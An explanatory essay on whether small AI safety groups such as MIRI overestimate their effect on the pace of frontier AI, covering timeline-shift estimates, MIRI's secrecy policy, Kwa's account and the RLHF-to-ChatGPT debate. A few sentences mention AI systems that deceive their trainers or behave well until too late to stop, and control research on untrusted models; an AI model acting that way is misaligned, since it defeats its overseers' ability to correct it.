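# Whether small AI safety groups overestimate their effect on the pace of large AI projects

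## The claim, the groups and the unit of measurement

AI safety groups are small organisations or teams whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its mathematical work on how an AI agent should reason; METR, which measures what AI models can do; and Redwood Research, which looks for ways to use AI models safely even when nobody can be sure of their intentions. Most employ a few dozen people or fewer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known in the field as frontier companies, employ thousands and train the most capable AI models in the world. People in the field use "capabilities" to mean what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely they do it.

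Some safety groups have withheld research because they feared that frontier companies would use it to build powerful AI sooner. Others have campaigned for slower development, or have written policies they hoped the companies would adopt and so take more time. These efforts make sense only if a few dozen people can change the schedules of companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Researchers disagree about whether they can. Some think safety groups greatly overrate their influence, while others think the groups underrate it and have already done a good deal to speed AI up, for instance by helping to found the companies.

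The answer affects what a group publishes and what it promises its funders. A group that overestimates its effect may keep useful safety work private, where nobody else can check it or build on it, to prevent an acceleration that would never have happened. It may also promise its funders a delay that it can't deliver. A group that underestimates its effect may do harm without realizing it, by publishing a method that companies use to build a better product.

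### Three beliefs about influence

People discussing "influence" tend to conflate three beliefs, and a group can be wrong about one and right about the others.

The first is "our research speeds companies up". This is true only if someone at a company reads the research, finds something in it that makes models more capable, and uses it before the company would have reached the same result another way. Researchers call an unintended gain of this kind a capabilities externality. If any of these steps fails, the effect is zero. The group mostly sees its own paper and perhaps some praise from company staff. It seldom sees whether the company used the research or got the result any sooner because of it, so it has to guess.

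The claim "our campaign slows them down" depends on a different chain of events. The group has to persuade somebody with power over the schedule, such as a legislature, a board or the company's own employees, and that party has to act. Competitors must then not cancel out the delay. If one company waits three months and a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime, the first company has lost three months without gaining the world any time.

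The third belief, "our work changes how they build", may have no bearing on pace. Suppose a safety group designs a test for dangerous abilities and a company adopts it. The company may run the test and still release its model on the day it had planned. The group has then changed a procedure, which may be very valuable, but not the release date. The visible signs of influence, such as a citation in a company's safety document or an invitation to test a model before release, are mostly evidence for the third belief, but people can easily mistake them for evidence for the first or the second.

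Someone who thinks the groups are too small for their campaigns to slow AI projects should, for the same reason, doubt that their papers speed projects up. It would be odd if the groups had more effect by accident than on purpose. Their papers might still have more effect than their campaigns because companies want to go faster, and so adopt whatever helps them and resist whatever slows them down. That explanation needs its own evidence about how companies behave.

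### Counterfactual effect and timeline shift

A group's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. This can be very different from the effect people feel they had. For example, the power fails on a street at night, a resident phones the electricity company, and the lights come back on two hours later. The resident may believe that the call restored them. But if the company's sensors had already detected the fault and a repair crew was on its way, the call had no counterfactual effect, because the lights would have come back at the same time anyway. If there were no sensors but a neighbour would have phoned ten minutes later, the call brought the lights back ten minutes sooner. It brought them back hours sooner only if everyone else was asleep and would have stayed asleep.

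The neighbour in this example stands for what writers on the subject call replaceability, the extent to which others would have done the same work soon anyway. AI research employs many well-paid people, and many of them are ready to do the same work.

For the pace of AI, the natural unit is the day. Take some definite level of capability, for example a model that can do a week of a programmer's work without help. Let T₁ be the date on which the first model reaches that level, given what the group did, and T₀ the date on which it would have happened if the group had not acted. The timeline shift is then

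T₀ − T₁, in days.

A positive number means that the group brought the capability forward, and a negative number means that the group delayed it. Nobody can observe T₀, the date the capability would have arrived without the group, so every estimate of a timeline shift rests on an argument about what that date would have been. Most disagreements about particular groups are also about that date.

Stating the effect in days makes vague claims comparable. "Accelerated the race" could mean by an afternoon or by two years, and a group should respond very differently to each. Using days also lets a group weigh the harm of publishing against the benefit. If a paper brings dangerous capabilities forward by a day and saves other safety researchers several months, the group should probably publish it.

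The size of a group's effect depends on what is being measured. A shift in one company's schedule may not shift the world's, which depends on whichever company gets there first. Saving a month on one component may bring the whole system forward by much less than a month if the company is waiting for chips or data anyway. The shift can also shrink over time. For example, a company may release a product early, but its rivals may still reach later milestones when they would have anyway. The effect of a group's whole existence also differs from its marginal influence, which is the change its additional work produces given what others are already doing. A group deciding whether to publish next month's paper needs the marginal figure, even if its founders changed a great deal fifteen years ago.

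The third belief only partly fits the unit. One can meaningfully ask how many days earlier a company adopted a safety test because of a group, but the answer measures the timing of safety practices rather than the pace of capabilities.

### The size of the field and of the companies

In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 400, though part of the growth comes from a more complete list of organisations. The estimates are based on staff pages and informed guesses, and are probably too low because they leave out many university researchers and much of the safety staff inside the companies. The true total for 2025 could be 50% higher, or even double. The typical organisation is very small. METR had about 31 people, Redwood Research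 about 10, and the average across some 70 technical groups was nine. The field has certainly grown since. Training fellowships expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, although not all of them will find jobs in the field.

On the other side, OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 during 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) relayed from two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan. Anthropic's headcount can be roughly estimated from its 2026 IPO prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, and $6.6 million per employee over the latest twelve months. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), which leaves about $2 billion for the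 last quarter. Revenue over the twelve months was therefore about $35 billion, which implies roughly 5,300 employees.

If OpenAI meets its target, the two companies together will have about twelve times as many staff as the safety field had in 2025. That ratio overstates their research workforce, because their totals include salespeople, lawyers and others who don't do research. But it may understate how much work the companies do. Mint reports that Anthropic told investors its own models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, and a company selling shares has an incentive to look productive. Still, if even a modest part of that gain is real, headcount no longer captures how much work a frontier company does. Safety groups can use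 the same models, but they have far less computing power to run them on.

The gap in money is wider. Manifund, a small grant-making platform, lists 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Their AI safety giving adds up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but that allocation covers catastrophic risks in general, so the AI safety share is somewhat smaller. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another. The forecasts are uncertain too. An earlier edition expected Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, to move $350 million in 2026, while the November edition expects $200 million. The totals exclude what governments and the companies themselves spend on safety.

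Financial Express reported that Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its operating costs for those six months were therefore about $17 billion, around nine times what all 13 funders expected to give in the full year. Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. About half of that is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year.

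The proportions could change, because much of the companies' wealth is set to go to charity. The technology news site TNW describes a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. Paying out a tenth of that each year would mean about $37 billion of new giving, for all causes. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion in total since 2014, also for all causes. If a tenth of the new money went to AI safety, it would be twice what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026. TNW points out the awkward result that the budget for independent scrutiny of the companies comes to depend on their share prices. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is already the second-largest funder on Manifund's list by expected giving.

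### Christiano's argument and the reply to it

Paul Christiano made an argument that rests on comparisons of size in *AMA* (2021), a public question-and-answer thread from 30 April and 1 May 2021. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had recently left OpenAI, where he managed the alignment team. Someone asked him to imagine that his research had clearly turned out bad for the world a hundred years later, and to explain what had happened. He gave five possibilities in rough order of plausibility. The first was that he had crowded out people who would have done better work. The last was that alignment research had hastened the arrival of dangerous AI, either because developers need its techniques to build anything with a large impact or because the promise of those techniques encourages them to invest.

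He then said that people in his circles often fear that a well-meant project will have some large bad side effect. He thought this fear was usually out of proportion and that most of them were making "a huge quantitative error". He was not sure exactly where they disagreed, but he suspected that he was more sceptical about anyone changing the world a great deal by accident, since large changes usually take a lot of effort. He thought a serious project was more likely to fail by making no difference.

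Christiano conceded that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in hindsight, because every action has unpredictable consequences. He also expected different numbers for people who try to gain political power or set out to undermine somebody else's plans. His argument is about side effects, so it bears directly on the belief that research speeds companies up. A campaign to slow the companies down is a deliberate attempt to undermine their plans, which he explicitly treated as a separate case.

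Another participant objected that AI was a special case, because the field began with people who wanted to do something useful and may have started something very dangerous. Anyone working near it should therefore watch for the same mistake. Christiano agreed that extreme caution makes sense in areas such as biosecurity, where doing damage is easier than preventing it. For AI, he gave what can be called the share-of-effort argument. Even if he spent all his time trying to push AI forward, which he wasn't doing, he would be a small part of that effort. He was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI arrived too early. He concluded that the benefit should exceed the harm unless alignment research is close to useless, in which case he would have better reasons to stop doing it.

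This argument contains two claims. The first is that a person who does a tiny part of all AI work can cause only a tiny part of its progress. The second is that whatever harm he does by speeding AI up is smaller than the good he does for safety. The second could be true even if the first were false, since a group might bring AI forward by a month and still do more good than harm. Only the first claim bears on whether safety groups overestimate their effect on pace, and it depends on progress being spread more or less evenly over the people who work on AI. If a handful of ideas account for much of the progress, a person's share of the headcount is a poor guide to his share of the progress.

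A commenter in the same thread challenged this step. It was probably Beth Barnes, who later founded METR; participants in later debates credit her with a comment to this effect. The commenter argued that if safety researchers are broadly correct about AI, then they are also right about some important features of how AI will develop, and most other machine learning researchers are surprisingly wrong about those features. In that case, a few people who see where things are going might contribute as much as a much larger part of the field. The commenter agreed that Christiano's overall point still stood, but thought Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everybody else.

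This "right early" reply is stronger than it may look, because safety researchers have staked their careers on its condition and can hardly reject it. But being right about the dangers of AI doesn't by itself make somebody good at building it. A group that expected large neural networks to keep improving with size, when most experts did not, would have known something very valuable to a company, while a group that expected future models to deceive their trainers would have known something useful mainly to people who want to prevent that. The insight also has to reach someone with the money to act on it, and the rest of the field has to stay wrong long enough to make the head start longer than a few weeks. The advantage disappears as more of the field comes to share the early view, so the reply could have been correct about 2021 and be much weaker in 2026.

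Another difficulty is that a group feels it was right early whether or not it was. A commenter in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* thought this had happened at MIRI. In the commenter's view, MIRI's plan for saving the world required it to reach the frontier of AI research with safer designs, so its people came to think their capabilities ideas were better than they were. This is one person's impression and proves little about MIRI, but it describes how a group could overrate itself without being dishonest.

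Sizes alone cannot settle either argument, but the two arguments lead to different expectations about particular cases. In several cases from the history of safety groups, someone claimed, feared or hoped for an effect on the pace of AI. If the share-of-effort argument is right, other people should have been only weeks or months from the same result each time a group appeared to speed things up. If the "right early" reply is right, there should be at least a few cases in which a small group acted on an idea that richer and larger organisations had known about for years and ignored.

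## MIRI's decision to keep its research private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, wrote on behalf of the staff in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI was a very small group, but one of his reasons was the fear that its ideas could help other people build powerful AI sooner.

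The private work included a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Modern neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. MIRI's researchers thought that systems built this way would be too opaque to align, and they wanted to find methods that were just as general but that people could understand from the start. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He said the work was far from practical uses such as sorting pictures of cats.

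### The reasons MIRI gave

Several of Soares's reasons for keeping the research private had nothing to do with the risk of speeding up AI projects. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-finished ideas takes time. He compared its work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists lost little by waiting for the equations. Soares also thought that people concentrate better when they aren't wondering how their work will look to outsiders, and he pointed to startup founders who work in secret for this reason. Waiting also let MIRI decide later which results to release and to whom.

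The fear about capabilities was a separate reason, which Soares explained with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it could not have sped up AI. Probability theory can't classify pictures on its own, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares didn't know which of the two MIRI's results would resemble. He thought it very hard to predict what other ideas an insight might lead to five or ten years later, and concluded that MIRI should delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

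He had also noticed that the fear was slowing MIRI down. Researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. At MIRI retreats where everybody knew nothing would be shared outside the group, researchers reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy they could have the idea first and worry about publication afterwards. Soares thought this helped even when they later decided the worry had been "paranoid or silly".

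This last reason depends on researchers fearing that their ideas were dangerous, whether or not they were, because otherwise they would not have shied away from them. If the danger was tiny, an accurate estimate of it would have freed them just as well as secrecy did, with fewer disadvantages. Secrecy's drawbacks were considerable. Soares expected that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and that it would lose some chances to help other safety researchers. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 money was less scarce and MIRI cared less about outreach, so it could accept them.

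The policy is therefore weaker evidence that MIRI overestimated its influence than it first appears, because MIRI might have chosen a similar policy just to work faster and concentrate better. Soares also conceded that the fear mattered less if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was close. If the deep learning of 2018 was about to produce AGI, MIRI's theories wouldn't have time to influence how companies built it. He didn't want to rely on this argument, because people at MIRI disagreed about how much time was left.

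### The conditions for a leaked idea to matter

Suppose a safety group has an idea and is deciding whether to share it. Sharing it brings advanced AI forward only if all of the following hold:

1. The idea is true, or works.
2. It makes AI more capable, rather than only safer or easier to understand.
3. It leaks, which here means that it reaches people at a frontier company through a paper, a conversation or a new employee.
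4. The company adopts it, so somebody there sees its value and puts staff and computing power behind it.
5. The company would not have found it soon anyway.

If each p stands for the probability of one condition given that the earlier ones hold, and D is the number of days saved when all five hold, then

expected timeline shift = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × D.

The probabilities below are invented, and D is set at 90 days in every column.

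| Condition | Doubtful | Even odds | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea is true | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| It is useful for capabilities | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| It leaks | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| A company adopts it | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| The company would not have found it soon | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| All five hold | 0.012% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Expected timeline shift | 16 minutes | 2.8 days | 29 days |

Even someone who thinks each step is very likely should expect no effect two times out of three. A group that considers only whether its idea is good will greatly overestimate its effect.

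The calculation can also underestimate a group's effect. The conditions are not independent, because a true and powerful idea is more likely than a mediocre one to leak and to find a sponsor. The later probabilities should therefore rise once the earlier conditions hold, and someone who guesses each number separately will tend to set them too low. The result also depends heavily on the size of D. MIRI was looking for a replacement for gradient descent, which might save years if it existed. If every condition has even odds, a possible gain of five years gives an expected shift of almost two months. A group also has many ideas, so these small shifts add up.

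Secrecy reduces only the chance of a leak. In the even-odds column, cutting that chance from 50% to 10% lowers the expected shift from 2.8 days to about half a day. The group would then have to decide whether avoiding a little over two days of expected acceleration was worth delaying its own research and everybody else's.

MIRI already had some evidence about whether others would use its ideas. It had published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, who recalled that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though it involved no practical engineering. Soares also remarked that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, MIRI's account of rational choice. This suggests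 that the kind of work MIRI was known for was unlikely to be adopted, though it doesn't show that a later result would have gone unused, since MIRI had never meant these two theories to be practical.

### What became of the programme

Soares had expected the policy to make MIRI's research significantly faster on the whole. Two years later, he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the part of the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope left in that work to keep it as their main focus. They had been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to new projects. Most of MIRI's other research also remained private by default.

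The failure doesn't show that secrecy slowed the programme down, since nobody ran a public version for comparison. It does bear on the first condition, because if the ideas didn't work, publishing them would probably not have sped anybody up. But Soares couldn't say why they had failed. He thought the theory might be wrong, the problem might be too hard, or MIRI might have carried out the research badly. If the cause was bad execution, a company with far more engineers than MIRI, which spent a little over $7.4 million that year, might have succeeded. The fear of speeding others up would then have had some basis.

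MIRI's hope and its fear both rested on the belief that a few people in Berkeley had a fair chance of replacing the foundations of machine learning. Anyone who believed that had good reason to worry about who else might use the result. MIRI's history may have made both the hope and the fear seem natural. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and it turned to the alignment problem only around 2003, after Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence doesn't bring greater morality.

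In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed. She thought research was still what MIRI did best and that MIRI would achieve more by persuading decision makers at AI companies.

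The same update weakens the case for the old policy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible to them that people could build catastrophic AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Soares had said in 2018 that the danger of helping capabilities would matter less in a situation close to this one. If companies can build such AI by scaling up existing methods, a new theory of optimization from a small institute can do little to speed them up. This judgement relies on hindsight, so it could not have settled the matter in 2018.

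MIRI has continued in the direction it took in 2024. In a fundraising post about its plans for 2026, MIRI (2025) described its governance work as finding ways to halt the development of superintelligence and taking them to policymakers. Its governance team has drafted a treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is meant to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Soares, now MIRI's president, proposed in an interview for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026) that the United States and China track advanced AI chips as they would nuclear material. On its website, MIRI says of its two decades of work that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency".

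### Working under the policy

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) is the most detailed public account of what the secrecy was like. Kwa worked with Soares after the 2017 programme had failed, on a small team that spent a year trying to understand how an idealised goal-directed mind would reason. Soares mentored the team for about one week in six. He kept most of his detailed models to himself because he thought they were close to insights about capabilities. He saw some benefit in sharing them, but he thought the team was unlikely to succeed, so the possible gain did not seem worth the risk.

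The team supposed that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was good for both capabilities and alignment. They feared that if they talked about their work, other alignment researchers would pick up this way of thinking, it would eventually reach OpenAI, and AI would advance faster. Kwa later judged that the team had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). He thought they had too little evidence for their theory and should have shared more.

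The team could share its own ideas but needed Soares's approval to pass on his. Because the aim was to learn to think like Soares, the team could not easily tell which ideas were whose. Before sharing an idea, they would have had to trace which others it came from, and in practice this discouraged them from sharing at all. When they did speak to an outsider, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, he pointed out so many problems with the project that Kwa said he would have left earlier had he heard them sooner.

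Kwa's colleague Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, disagreed with him about the secrecy rules. Gillen found them "basically reasonable" and said that he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He agreed with Kwa that the project had failed if the standard was solving any part of alignment. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and its difficulty communicating with Soares, so the poor results can't be blamed on secrecy alone.

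A reader of the dialogue called the theory about OpenAI "an extraordinary thing to believe" and asked for the evidence. Kwa roughly estimated a 15% chance that the mindset was useful. If it was, he gave it a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if they talked to many people without publishing, for a combined chance of between 2% and 7.5%. Earlier, when he had more faith in the methods, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, for a combined chance of between 7% and 22.5%. He admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in matters like this.

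Kwa's estimate leaves out whether the company would have worked the same things out on its own. If there was an even chance of that, his later figures fall to between 1% and 4%. Without that adjustment, his figures imply that caution lowered the chance of a harmful leak from 7.5% to about 2%. It would therefore have made no difference to capabilities in roughly 19 years out of 20, but the team bore its drawbacks every year. Whether caution was worthwhile depends on how bad the leak would have been, which Kwa did not estimate in days.

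Soares objected to how people described his belief. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities if he tried, but he was not confident that any one of them worked, and he noted that most ideas don't. This claim is much more modest than the one his critics found extraordinary, and it fits the low figures above. He also said that the agreement left questions of privacy to the judgement of Vivek Hebbar, another member of the team, not his own. Kwa then corrected his own account, saying that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases and that the team had usually preferred to ask him. It seems that the team had come to see the rules as stricter than Soares did.

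### The case against withdrawal

In October 2023, less than three weeks after Kwa's dialogue appeared, 307th, a user of the online forum LessWrong, extended the criticism from MIRI to safety researchers in general. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, 307th (2023) distinguished three ways of slowing AI. Governments can restrict everybody, the leading companies can agree to pause together, or individuals who worry about AI can avoid work that might speed it up. 307th called the last of these "individual withdrawal" and included in it both refusing jobs at AI companies and not publishing safety research.

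307th argued that withdrawal can't stop AI and can delay it only slightly, because most people in the field don't share the worry and will carry on. Meanwhile, safety researchers lose touch with the people who build the most advanced systems, talk less to one another and avoid the most promising topics. Any serious plan for making a general intelligence safe will involve some understanding of how to build one, so a researcher who avoids everything that could help capabilities may end up avoiding everything useful. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a later LessWrong post, describes how people who study alignment say little about how they expect advanced AI to work, for fear of helping to build it, which makes it much harder for them to discuss how difficult alignment is.

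In the comments, 307th added a psychological explanation. The effects of any one person's work on AI, good or bad, are indirect and uncertain. Someone who is afraid will doubt an uncertain benefit but readily believe in an equally uncertain harm. If this is right, we would expect safety groups to overestimate the acceleration they cause and underestimate the good their papers do. 307th offered this as an impression and gave no data.

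The essay is weakest on its central quantity, the length of the delay, which 307th called minor at the start but left readers to guess at the end. The essay also combines very different decisions. Hundreds of talented engineers who refuse to join frontier companies may well slow them more than one institute withholding a theorem, but they also give up more chances to influence the companies from inside. An argument about the combined effect of these decisions doesn't settle whether a particular researcher should publish a particular result.

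Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that he accepted many of the drawbacks but preferred to decide case by case. He thought people should clearly withhold an idea if it is true and anybody who builds AGI must discover it along the way. A safety researcher who has such an idea early can keep it private, go on thinking about it, and discuss it openly once somebody else has published it. The safety work that depends on the idea will still be possible later, and the researcher will not have given the companies a head start.

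The size of that head start limits what his strategy can achieve. If others will find the idea in two months, withholding it prevents at most two months of acceleration, and usually much less, because the companies also need other things to make progress. Public safety work on the idea starts two months late. If others need five years, both the possible acceleration and the delay to safety work are much larger. The strategy therefore works best when the safety work can be done quickly at the end, and badly when it takes many years of steps that build on one another, as Soares expected of deconfusion. The researcher also needs some way to know when to share the idea. If a company finds it and keeps it as a trade secret, the researcher may keep withholding it long after the reason to do so has gone.

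When 307th advised people to stop thinking about acceleration altogether, Byrnes replied that some actions speed AI up a great deal for very little safety benefit, and that people who decide in advance not to look for these actions won't notice them. This answers 307th on an important point, because the advice would be safe only if no such actions existed. A researcher can believe that most of her work has almost no effect on the pace of AI and still hold back the rare idea that might speed it up. Other commenters disagreed about how common such harmful actions were. One wrote that the net effect of safety researchers on progress "effectively rounds to zero", while another thought it clear that some of them had already shortened the time to advanced AI significantly.

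We can't tell from MIRI's case which of those two opinions is right, because MIRI kept private the ideas that would show whether the fear was justified. Outsiders can't try them, companies can't report whether they would have used them, and if a company later found the same thing, only MIRI would know. One participant in the discussion of Kwa's account assumed that Soares and Yudkowsky said little about their evidence because explaining it would give the ideas away. Byrnes admitted that he could not tell whether MIRI or its critics were right, because he didn't know the secrets. If MIRI had kept dated records of its ideas and opened them once others had published the same results, people could at least see how far ahead it had been, though they would still have to guess what a company would have done with the extra time.

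## Human feedback training and the release of ChatGPT

MIRI kept its ideas private, so nobody can check what a company would have done with them. By contrast, a small team of safety researchers at OpenAI published its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The team developed RLHF between 2017 and 2020, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. People who regret this work and people who defend it have both estimated how much it sped up AI, in dollars and in weeks.

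The team was small, but it worked inside a frontier company and used that company's money and computers. An outside group has to get its ideas to a company and win support for them there, which this team could do almost automatically. People disagree about how much RLHF added to AI's capabilities or revenue, and whether someone else would soon have done the same work.

### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it do what a user asks. If someone types a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this for GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

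OpenAI's researchers first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Feedback was cheap in this step because nobody had to be paid to read the answers.

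Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. For every pair in which a contractor ranked answer A above answer B, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers A. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A's score is higher by 2. By ranking just nine answers, a contractor compares 36 such pairs.

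The last step maximises the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the model after the supervised step, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts from the answers it learned to imitate. Without it, the model might settle on strange answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

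### The team's motive

Paul Christiano, whose share-of-effort argument opened the debate about small groups, told the history of the project in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it towards the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to and an AI might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He had ideas for more advanced methods, in which AI systems would help people judge. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail later. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection.

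Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The first project trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A mid-2017 prototype with language models didn't look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved the method on text summarisation until it seemed ready for use in products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and others, led by Ryan Lowe, put the work into production.

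Most of the safety benefit was supposed to come from the methods that would follow RLHF. Christiano has conceded that these didn't work well on GPT-3. He had expected them to become interesting with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and says he was off by a factor of about 100. He thinks the best argument that the early work achieved little is that safety researchers could have worked on other things until somebody else built RLHF. But if others were about to build it, the team also did little to speed up capabilities.

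### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Ouyang and colleagues called their models InstructGPT. Their best-known result is that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. RLHF matched the benefit of a hundredfold increase in size only as measured by contractors' preferences on the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, though people sometimes read the result more broadly. The comparison also combines the effects of the supervised step and reinforcement learning, because the larger model had received neither.

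In the paper's comparisons at 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to a GPT-3 that had gone through only the supervised step about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore made a clear difference beyond imitation, though the supervised step alone produced much of the improvement over plain GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the preferences of those who had.

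InstructGPT also became worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, which the researchers largely fixed by mixing some of the original training back in. RLHF had made the model easier to use but had not added to its knowledge. It therefore affected the pace of AI mainly through revenue, because a model that does what people ask is easier to sell, and sales pay for larger models.

*What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, traces ChatGPT to a second safety project, WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was working on it in 2021 and persuaded several safety researchers to join by arguing that looking things up would make models more honest. ChatGPT took over much of WebGPT's code and used techniques from InstructGPT, and a member of the team described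 it as "WebGPT minus the Web". Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also credits Schulman with leading the creation of ChatGPT. The rest of this account comes from one former colleague and his conversations, but if it is right, safety researchers contributed to both ChatGPT's training method and its direct predecessor.

### The estimates of January 2023

Christiano published his defence on 25 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well, and that many others would have developed it by the time it became important. He also repeated the share-of-effort argument and added that returns diminish as more people work at the same time, but he allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn the argument.

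In a footnote he added much later, Christiano estimated the effect of his own work from 2017 to 2020, including his part in early language model training. His wild guess was that this work placed him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, which brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The figures are consistent, since a few tenths of a percent of four years is between three and six days. They also show that he didn't credit everyone in the field equally. If ten thousand people were advancing AI at the time, the average share would have been a hundredth of a percent, and his own would have been about thirty times that.

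Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also did not think such a system was bound to appear soon, because a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 and no other company had built an RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

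Christiano at first called the $10 billion unreasonable. He listed other things that had affected investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders and the surprising power of the underlying network design. He thought that if each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, their effects would add up to far more than the investment they were meant to explain.

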